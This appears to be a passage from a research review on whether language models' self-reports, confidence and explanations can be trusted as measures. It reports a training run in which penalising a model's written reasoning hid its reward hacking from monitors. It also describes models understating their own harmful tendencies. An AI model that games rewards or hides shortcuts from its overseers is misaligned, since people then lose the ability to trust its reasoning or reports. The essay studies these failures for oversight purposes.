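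Across 24 prompts, accuracy ranged from chance (50.1%) to 84%. The best prompt combined a vague question with meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document on introspection instead reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

Gemma was just as sensitive in the image experiment. Asking about the thought before asking about the image reduced correct reports from 34.7% to zero. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues then steered the model towards reporting an injection, correct reports rose to 38.7%, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images, so the information had still been present when the model failed to report it. But a different wording made Gemma report injected thoughts for 93% of pictures of objects when nothing had been injected. For example, it reported the thought "temptation" for a picture of an apple.

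Lederman and Mahowald found that some of the affirmative answers come from the style of the prompt. At many layers, injections made Qwen claim that *another* model had received a thought about as often as they made it claim this about itself. In a setting where this did not happen, Qwen still reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and answered yes in 16.3% of trials to a question about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. Questions about its own injected thoughts produced more affirmative answers than any of these other questions. Lindsey's control used unrelated factual questions, which would not have revealed this bias.

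### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald accept that models detect injections but argue that models often don't identify the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whatever concept was injected. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the response, and correct ones came later, as many as 43 words in. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the right concept much less, especially after injections in later layers. On their account, the model detects a disturbance and then guesses, and continued injection pushes some guesses towards the right word.

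If that account is right, steering alone should produce the right word about as often as the introspective question does. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested this by keeping the injection the same and asking Gemma for the first word that came to mind. Gemma gave the exact concept in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when they asked about injected thoughts, so steering alone does not fully explain its answers. None of the other five models named the concept clearly more often when asked about injected thoughts. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61.3% of injections but named only 3.3% of the concepts, fewer than the 8.7% it produced through steering alone.

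Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found information about which concept the steering had introduced. When their model had to choose from nine concepts, it favoured the right one almost always for "programming" and usually for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". They measured this two layers before the end of the model. Lederman and Mahowald reply that earlier steering could make a concept more probable without the model having recognised it. The objection therefore holds for some models and concepts but not for all, and a model's "yes" is generally more trustworthy than the concept it then names.

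### A changed activation or a strange prompt?

Singh and colleagues question whether a model's "yes" means "someone changed my activations" or only "something is unusual", since both are true on exactly the same trials in Lindsey's design. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt insisted that the model was obsessed with a concept. When the only options were an injection or nothing, Gemma 3 27B classified 48.5% of these trials as injections, but only 10.9% of the trials with real injections.

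They then added prompt manipulation as a third option. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's answers under one of the two wordings they tried.

| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama chose both "injection" and "prompt manipulation" more often for real injections than for manipulated prompts. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, its reports have poor discriminant validity.

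Llama may have struggled with the test for reasons unrelated to introspection, since it missed more than half of the manipulations even though they were written out for it. Singh and colleagues also injected at layer 2 of 80, the setting at which Llama was most accurate. A change that early may resemble a change to the input words more closely than Lindsey's injections did.

Other results show that strange text alone does not always produce such reports. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's earlier reply, "Ok", with an unexplained "Bread", and neither of their models reported an injection when there was none. Zou and colleagues put the concept words into the text, but this did not lead models to the right position. A disturbance of the right size is not always enough either. In the image experiment, Gemma reported none of 150 random directions added at the same relative strength as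 the concepts.

Zou and colleagues also argue that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the report depends on an internal change and doesn't simply translate it into words. For introspection, Singh and colleagues require a representation *about* the model's own states. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activations grew too large would detect many injections without such a representation. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that neither passing nor failing their three-way test would prove whether a model has one.

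A measure can be useful even if that dispute isn't settled, but its users need to know which changes it responds to. The model's account of what caused a change seems especially unreliable. In some prompts, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told Qwen that they had retrained its weights, and Qwen detected injections about as well as when they described the method correctly.

### From injected states to ordinary ones

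When the researchers changed an activation but kept the text the same, the report changed to match, so some reports depend causally on internal states. This meets Borsboom's requirement that variations in the attribute cause variations in the result, at least for certain injections, models and prompts. It doesn't show that a model's ordinary reports are accurate. Steering also changed models' happiness ratings, but those ratings barely tracked the probe scores from the conversation before the question.

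An ordinary state might be too weak to affect the report, or take a form that the reporting mechanism can't use. Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's direction into a part linked to words the model might say and a remainder. The first part made up only 6% to 7% of the direction's variance, but it produced reports almost as often as the most effective injections, while the remainder produced few. A model may therefore be unable to report much of what it represents. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point to earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it added numbers had little to do with how it had added them.

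One of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary use because the prompt did not mention injections. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. It more often accepted the word as intended if Lindsey had also injected the concept "bread" into the activations for the text before the reply. Injecting a different concept, or injecting "bread" only after the reply, did not have the same effect. The model's answers apparently drew on its earlier activations, but it may have used them to work out, when asked, what it would have said, rather than to recall an intention.

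Training can make models detect steering much more reliably. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained smaller open models to do this, and Singh and colleagues cite a detection rate of 95.5% with no false alarms for one of them. But the skill these models learn may work only for injections. Reports of ordinary states are harder to check because those states usually arise from the text, so a model could report them correctly by interpreting the text, without detecting its own state.

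## Self-descriptions compared with behaviour and with an outside observer

Researchers can test a model's reports about its ordinary tendencies without injecting anything into its activations. They can check whether a self-description predicts what the model does, and whether the model predicts its own behaviour better than a different model can from the same evidence. A self-description can be accurate without being better than an outsider's prediction. For example, a chatbot that describes itself as polite is probably right, but anyone who has used a few chatbots would have guessed the same. A model has privileged access if it can use information about its own state that an observer with the same text doesn't have.

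### A questionnaire about the habits of chatbots

Earlier studies gave models personality tests written for people and found that the answers predicted behaviour poorly. Those tests might have covered the wrong traits, so *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The researcher kept 100 items, which measured five traits.

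The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards. Answers to items on the same trait agreed closely, and models gave nearly the same answers across runs. The researcher also collected 2,500 responses to everyday prompts to measure behaviour. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the responses, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

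| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, but the self-reports mostly matched neither. Noise in the human ratings explains only part of this, because correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 would still have been possible despite it. Guardedness, meaning caution and refusal, was the trait people rated most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters judged it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though this could be chance with only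 25 models. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

The result for responsiveness shows the risk of common method variance. Self-reports correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but at 0.18 with human ratings, so a developer who validated the questionnaire only against model judges would have concluded that it worked. The difference between the correlations is barely significant, so it is only suggestive. Controlling for length and formatting did not remove the agreement between self-reports and model judges.

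### Asking about one particular action

Broad traits only weakly predict specific acts in people too. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared questions about broad traits with more specific ones, based on a psychological theory that predicts an action from a person's attitudes and intentions towards it. For the specific questions, they asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it was cautious in general.

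They tested 11 models on four tasks: the card game for risk-taking, a conformity test for sycophancy, a two-stage confidence task for honesty, and a word-sorting test for implicit bias. For each model, they varied the temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire wording, then correlated self-reports with behaviour across about 54 combinations of these settings. This tests whether a single model's self-reports and behaviour change together, whereas the study using the 300-item questionnaire compared different models.

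| Task | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation in separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation for the first three tasks was 0.40, close to the value of about 0.47 for people. Correlations for broad personality traits never exceeded 0.07 on those tasks.

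Giving the questionnaire and the behavioural task in the same conversation can reintroduce circularity, because the model's answers are still in the prompt during the task. If a model has just endorsed going along with the group, that endorsement can make it more likely to do so. The behaviour then confirms a self-report that helped to cause it, which is a form of criterion contamination.

The last column supports this explanation for sycophancy. It gives the correlation between a model's behaviour after the questionnaire and its behaviour in a fresh conversation under the same settings. For sycophancy this correlation was about zero, while the self-reports stayed fairly consistent (0.59), so moving the questionnaire changed the behaviour more than it changed the self-reports.

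The honesty task gives the best evidence that a self-report can predict behaviour across conversations. But the behaviour measured in that task is the model's stated confidence, so the two measures may share a method. In the implicit bias task, stronger stated intentions to sort words without prejudice were associated with more stereotyped sorting. That relation is stable enough to be informative, but a user who took the stated intention at face value would predict the opposite of the actual behaviour. Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports more stable but did not restore the correlation.

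### Explanations of single decisions

Models do better when they explain a decision they have just made. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make judgements such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Another model then predicted what the first would decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the share of correct predictions, the score is

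gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it gains 9 of the 30 possible percentage points, or 30% of the possible improvement. The 18 models' explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement.

Some explanations were worse than none. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on which model was explaining itself, all five predicting models were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. But when the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men.

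Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. They attribute the difference to privileged access. That inference depends on ruling out other reasons a model might predict itself well.

### A model's guess about its own temperature

Comșa and Shanahan proposed counting a report as introspection if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. In their example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then judges whether its sampling temperature is high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person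 can correctly report a fever, and the fever helped to cause the report, but anyone else in the room could have made the same report by reading the thermometer.

They repeated the experiment with four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. Whatever the setting was, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence. Their reports were based on the style of the text, which the prompt had determined.

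In a second experiment, models judged the temperature used to generate their own sentences and other models' sentences, and did no better than chance on either. The software applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, so the setting can influence a later report only through the words that were sampled. A model could still have an advantage in judging its own sentences, because it computes how improbable each word was. But a short sentence provides little evidence, and the results gave no sign that the models used it.

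Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which introspection must give information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same or less computation.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar requirement when testing whether models can *control* their internal states. An earlier study had reported such control, but its models could write new sentences, so they could raise a probe's "moral" score just by writing about kindness. Aoki and colleagues instead made four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, they gave the model a score from a probe of its activations, without explaining what the score measured. The effects were small and were not consistent across models and datasets.

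### Training one model to predict another

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed the standard test of privileged access in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict simple properties of their own answers, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, without writing out any reasoning. Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer.

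The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, though generally more capable, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap, since its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

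In another experiment, they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical behaviour. Where its behaviour changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

The ability was narrow. Models could not predict the main character of a story they would write, or the length of a response. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user questioned it. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model internally computes the answer it would give and then extracts the property it was asked about, which would work only for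 short answers.

### Is the advantage only similarity?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer another explanation. Models that resemble each other predict each other better, and every model resembles itself most. Similarity alone might let Llama predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o can.

They tested this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start training. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to the two. This gave a direct measure of its preference. They also asked the model which sentence was better. For each pair of models A and B, they correlated A's answers with B's direct preferences and fitted

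correlation = b₀ + b₁ × similarity(A, B) + b₂ × same(A, B)

where "same" is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. Privileged access would make b₂ positive, because a model would match itself better than its similarity to itself predicts. They found no such effect for grammar, or in a second experiment on predicting words.

This doesn't directly refute Binder and colleagues, because Song, Mahowald and Hu did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder's models also did badly before training. But it shows that the earlier experiment lacked a control. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so a fairer comparison for Llama would be a nearly identical model trained on the same examples. The same objection applies to Mayne and colleagues' explanations. A model's account of one patient reflects its assumptions about heart disease, which also shape its next decision. Another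 model can agree about the first patient but make different assumptions.

Lindsey takes the middle position that models do predict themselves better, because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this need not involve any awareness of their own processing. Whether this counts as introspection then depends largely on the definition. If Llama succeeds by computing the answer it would have given, it uses something that GPT-4o lacks. But a third party could run Llama on the original question with about the same amount of computation, so the result might not count as introspection under Song, Lederman and colleagues' definition.

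### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with a much wider range of behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating model renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30. Each such experiment yields a question about whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer comes from rerunning the model with that edit, so it doesn't depend on anyone's explanation.

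Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions about their own behaviour and about each other's, with 23,944 examples each. Training on such questions made models much better at predicting their own behaviour, including in kinds of conversation they had not seen in training. But the model trained on the other model's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own, in both directions.

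Belinda Li and colleagues earlier found a self-advantage with the same two models, on the narrower question of whether a hint planted in the prompt had changed an answer. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or a model may first need to learn its general habits from many examples before privileged information can help. *Agentic Large Language Models* judges the evidence on privileged access to be mixed, which is still a fair description. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing whether the decision and the report share the same internal computation, instead of measuring accuracy.

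### Forecasts that fit any assistant

These experiments concern single answers, but developers often want to know about general tendencies, such as how often a model gives in to pushback. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict such rates in nine behavioural evaluations. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, which gave 12 configurations. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer in each of many school and university subjects. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates.

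| What the predictor received | The model about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (the model about AI agents in general) |
| The model's measured record in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 (an outside analyst with the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (the model about AI agents in general) |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not appear to. The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, is more capable than some of the models it profiled, so its lead over them could reflect general ability. However, models predicted no better from their own records than from other models' records. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance.

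The average of other models' predictions about *themselves* did better still, at 0.35. Averaging removes some of the noise in individual predictions, which gives the average an unfair advantage over a single model's predictions. A fairer comparison pairs each model's predictions with every model's behaviour. In that comparison, the predictions correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

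Self-knowledge can help a model predict its own behaviour only where models differ. In an evaluation of general knowledge, models did badly on the same subjects, and only about 4% of the reliably measured variation was specific to one model. In some tests of agents that share was as high as 97%, so a model with privileged access would have had much more to report. Predictions made from the exact test questions added a little to what the average behaviour of other models already showed (a partial correlation of 0.12). This could reflect some self-knowledge or a careful reading of the questions.

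The word "you" had one consistent effect, which was to lower models' estimates where a high rate was harmful. They put their own rate 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points below when they had the exact questions.

Training models on their own records improved some predictions but also changed the models' behaviour, so a model could end up describing how it used to behave. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that this need not happen. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B's explanations kept matching its behaviour as it changed, as long as at least 70% of the training labels matched its current behaviour. At 60% or below, the explanations matched neither its new nor its original behaviour.

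*The Quine Test* (2026) reports a similar result for written self-portraits. When a model and an observer had the same information and prompt, it made no detectable difference which of them wrote the description.

### Whose activations predict a mistake?

A model's activations might contain private information that its reports leave out. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or those of another model that had read the same question. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and five sets of questions, three factual and two mathematical.

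On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. But the models got mostly the same questions right and wrong, agreeing in about 80% of factual cases and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe could therefore predict one model's mistakes by detecting that another model was about to make the same ones.

Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its correctness better than the other model's activations did, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The gain in AUROC was about 5% of the gap between the other model's score and a perfect one. The advantage appeared roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers and grew in later ones. There was no advantage on mathematical questions. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on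 a factual question depends on what the model has memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect.

Selecting only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong also puts the outside observer at a disadvantage. If the second model's activations correctly indicate that it will succeed, the first model must fail, so a signal that normally helps predict the first model's success is now misleading. The result is good evidence that activations contain information specific to one model, but a poor estimate of how much that information adds in ordinary use, for which the full test sets are a better guide. A probe's success also does not show that the model could report the same information.

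### Useful predictions without privileged access

A prediction is useful if it is accurate enough, even if someone else could have made it. People often predict their own behaviour from what they know about people in general. A model can likewise predict that it will struggle with an obscure subject from knowing that AI systems usually do. Even if the model has no privileged access to its internal states, its explanation of a decision can save a user from having to find out which facts mattered, and its stated confidence can help predict when it will abstain.

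But if the model has no special knowledge of itself, there is no reason to prefer its self-descriptions to other sources. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, asking how AI agents in general would behave gave predictions that were at least as good as the model's predictions about itself, and less flattering. The measured behaviour of other models was a much better predictor, with an average correlation of 0.53, but a developer can use it only for situations in which someone has already tested other models.

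Generic predictions are least informative about a model that differs from the rest. Suppose 19 of 20 assistants refuse to falsify a record and one agrees. If each predicts its own behaviour from general knowledge of assistants, all 20 will predict that they refuse. The predictions will be 95% accurate, and the one wrong prediction will come from the assistant that falsifies the record.

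## Which alignment decisions these measures can support

How much evidence a measure needs depends on what it has to predict and which errors would do serious harm. For example, a measure might be right about 19 of 20 assistants and wrong only about the one that falsifies records. A company could still use it to choose which answers to double-check, but a developer that relied on it to release that assistant would be making a serious mistake.

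### Sending doubtful answers to a person

To decide which answers a person should review, a company only needs to predict which ones are wrong, whether or not the model believes them. The main danger is a wrong answer that the model gives confidently, because nobody will review it.

If a review costs c, an unnoticed error costs L, and reviewers catch every error they see, a review is worth its cost when

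P(wrong) > c/L

At $4 per review and $100 per error, the threshold is an error rate of 4%. In the finance study described earlier, answers that stayed consistent when the question changed were still wrong 5.8% of the time. Leaving them unreviewed would cost $5.80 each on average, so the company should review them too, and the consistency score would save it nothing. If an error cost only $50, the threshold would be 8%, and the company could use the score to skip reviewing the consistent answers.

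An AUROC can't show whether a measure can support a decision, because it doesn't account for how harmful each kind of error would be. Althoubi argues for judging confidence signals by the decisions they change. The vote weightings Althoubi tried matched a plain majority vote in 98.5% of cases and were right in 56.3% of the rest.

The best signal also varies between settings. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared Claude, GPT-5 and Llama agents on the same 100 questions. Differences between repeated runs predicted failure better than stated confidence, which was near or below chance, and combining the two brought no benefit. But Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence did much better than agreement with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

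A company therefore needs correct answers for a sample of its own questions. The sample has to include questions chosen at random from those the model answered confidently, because reviewers who see only the doubtful answers can't tell how many of the confident ones are wrong. Reviewers should also grade the answers without seeing the model's confidence, which could influence their verdicts.

### Why a second output adds little

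The company might try to catch more errors by sending an answer to a person if either of two checks flags it, for example low stated confidence or disagreement among repeated answers. Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine two imperfect tests for a disease. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the chance that both tests miss a case as the product of their miss rates plus a covariance. If m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, this is

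P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If each check misses 20% of wrong answers and the misses are independent, both checks miss 4% of them. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, both checks miss 12% (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12).

| Correlation between misses | Both checks miss | Second check misses, among errors the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
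| 1 | 20% | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.5, three times as many errors get past both checks as would if the checks were independent. The second check does worst on the errors that the first one missed, which are the ones the company most needs it to catch.

According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, researchers can assume that two tests are independent only if they rest on different biology, as a visual examination of tissue and a PCR test for genetic material do. A model's stated confidence and its repeated answers come from the same weights, so a misconception in those weights can affect both.

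Even models from different companies make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The answer key for the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula from survey statistics, k judges with an average error correlation r are worth

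k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges, which gives 2.18 for these nine. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, since a third of the items came from the group on which people disagreed most.

The same thing happens on questions with firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Choosing models with different origins may not help either. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that two models gave the same wrong answer more often than they would if their errors were independent. The excess was 10.3 percentage points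 for pairs with a common pre-training lineage and 11.6 points for pairs without one.

Contradictions can reveal an error without an answer key, because a model that asserts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them. But as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, errors that are shared and internally consistent produce no contradictions. Looking up an answer in a database or running the code a model wrote is a better second check, because it doesn't depend on what any model learned.

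### Comparing two versions of a model

A developer comparing two versions doesn't need the true value of a state, only the direction and rough size of the change. Some errors then cancel. If a measure m equals the state x plus a bias b, the difference between the versions is

m₂ − m₁ = (x₂ − x₁) + (b₂ − b₁)

When a developer compares two versions of a model, a bias that is the same in both cancels out. But an update can change the bias along with the state, and the developer may then choose a version whose outputs don't show a problem over one whose outputs do. The fall in spontaneous mentions of testing from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is probably such a change in bias.

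The relation between a measure and its target can even reverse. Althoubi found cases where a high probability for the answer predicted a correct answer when the model's reasoning mode was off and a wrong one when it was on, although the weights were the same. A developer comparing an old version of a model with a new one therefore has to check the measure on both against the same outside standard, such as an answer key, an implanted fact or an injected concept, and confirm that it responds the same way.

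### Penalising the written reasoning

Training on a measure is an especially direct way to change its bias. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, also called reward hacking, means earning a high score without doing the task properly. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

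Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% is the drop in how often hacking-related words appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when the solutions suggested that it had grown.

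This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, Google found that the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, which might have increased during training anyway.

A model can avoid a penalty on open mentions of shortcuts by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Training rewards both, and the second may be easier to learn. Anthropic has made this mistake as well as Google, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). The post speculates that many teams were building training tasks in parallel, that any of these tasks could expose the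 reasoning by accident, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all.

### Training a model to state its own success rate

Developers can also train on a measure deliberately. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to make Gemma 3 4B's confidence reports more informative by teaching the model to state in one answer what repeated sampling would show. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of correct answers into a confidence figure, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model to give its most common answer with that figure.

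The planned version of the experiment failed. Cacioli had kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. Nearly all of these questions had high confidence figures, so the training data contained few examples of when to report low confidence. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained a model on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774 on new questions. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence figures stayed at 0.501. The model trained on the unshuffled figures almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it marked 95% and 22.3% of those it marked 5%, so the figures separated answers that were probably right from those that were probably wrong, but they were not accurate probabilities.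 The model also answered fewer questions correctly than before (49.7% compared with 57.2%), which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from better monitoring and how much from different answers.

The training figures depend on an answer key because they count correct samples, although Cacioli describes them as coming from the model's own samples and not from an external standard. The AUROC of 0.999 that Cacioli reports for the ten-sample score has the same problem. That score already uses the key, so a user who didn't know the right answers couldn't calculate it.

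After this kind of training, stated confidence and repeated sampling no longer confirm each other, because the stated figure is a learned prediction of what sampling would show. If both pick out the same doubtful answers, that mainly indicates that the training worked, whereas before training it was at least weak evidence that they reflected a common state. This is another case of criterion contamination, and it would be worse if a developer had no answer key and trained on raw agreement. A wrong answer that appeared ten times out of ten would then get a figure of 95%, and the model would learn to be confident about the errors that resampling can't catch.

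The trained reports can still help a company decide which answers to review, because Cacioli checked them against correct answers to questions outside the training set. A researcher would need evidence that wasn't used in the training, such as a change in the reports after steering, to learn whether the reports reflect an internal state.

### Acting on reported welfare or preferences

Anthropic first published a detailed alignment assessment and a welfare assessment in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. When a developer acts on what a model reports about its own welfare, no later event shows whether the report was right. If the reports are accurate and the developer ignores them, it may harm something whose interests matter. If they reflect only trained habit and the developer acts on them, it may give up useful work or weaken its oversight for no benefit.

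Economists have a similar problem when they ask people what a cleaner river is worth, because there is no market price to compare the answers with. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) propose judging language models with the methods economists developed for such surveys. As in psychology, the answers should change as theory predicts, and different ways of asking should produce consistent answers. Respondents' answers should also match what they do.

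The study tested six models with a published survey about water quality. Each model advised a household whether to vote for a cleanup that would cost it a yearly tax for five years. Across nine scenarios, three incomes and ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000, the models gave 16,200 voting recommendations.

In theory, support should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended "yes" in all 600 votes of the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. At that level, Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended "yes", and GPT-5.6 Terra did in 8% of votes. A cleanup of the whole region should also be worth at least as much as a cleanup of the local area it contains. Sonnet 5 and Terra met this requirement in every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o violated it in five of eight.

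Agreement between methods was poorer. Haiku voted for a $3,000 tax every time, but when asked for the highest acceptable tax, it typically answered between $575 and $1,650. Letting it reason first multiplied its answers by 2.8. Two statistical estimates did agree, but Alexander and Kling call this a weak test because both use the same votes. The newest models passed every theoretical test that could be scored, yet valued the cleanup at about four and six times as much as people did.

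Coherent answers are not necessarily correct. A model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income, or because its training data included the economics papers that describe the tests. Alexander and Kling also could not compare the models' statements with their actions, because a model never pays the tax.

The same three checks would suit a model's report about itself. Suppose a model reports that it would rather end abusive conversations than continue them. This preference should get stronger as the abuse gets worse, and weaker if leaving would harm the user. It should not depend on the order of the options or on the interviewer's tone, as Claude Mythos 5.1's welfare ratings did. The preference should also appear when the model chooses between two conversations without rating either. Finally, if the developer gives the model a way to leave and nobody has asked about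 its preferences, the model should use it in abusive conversations.

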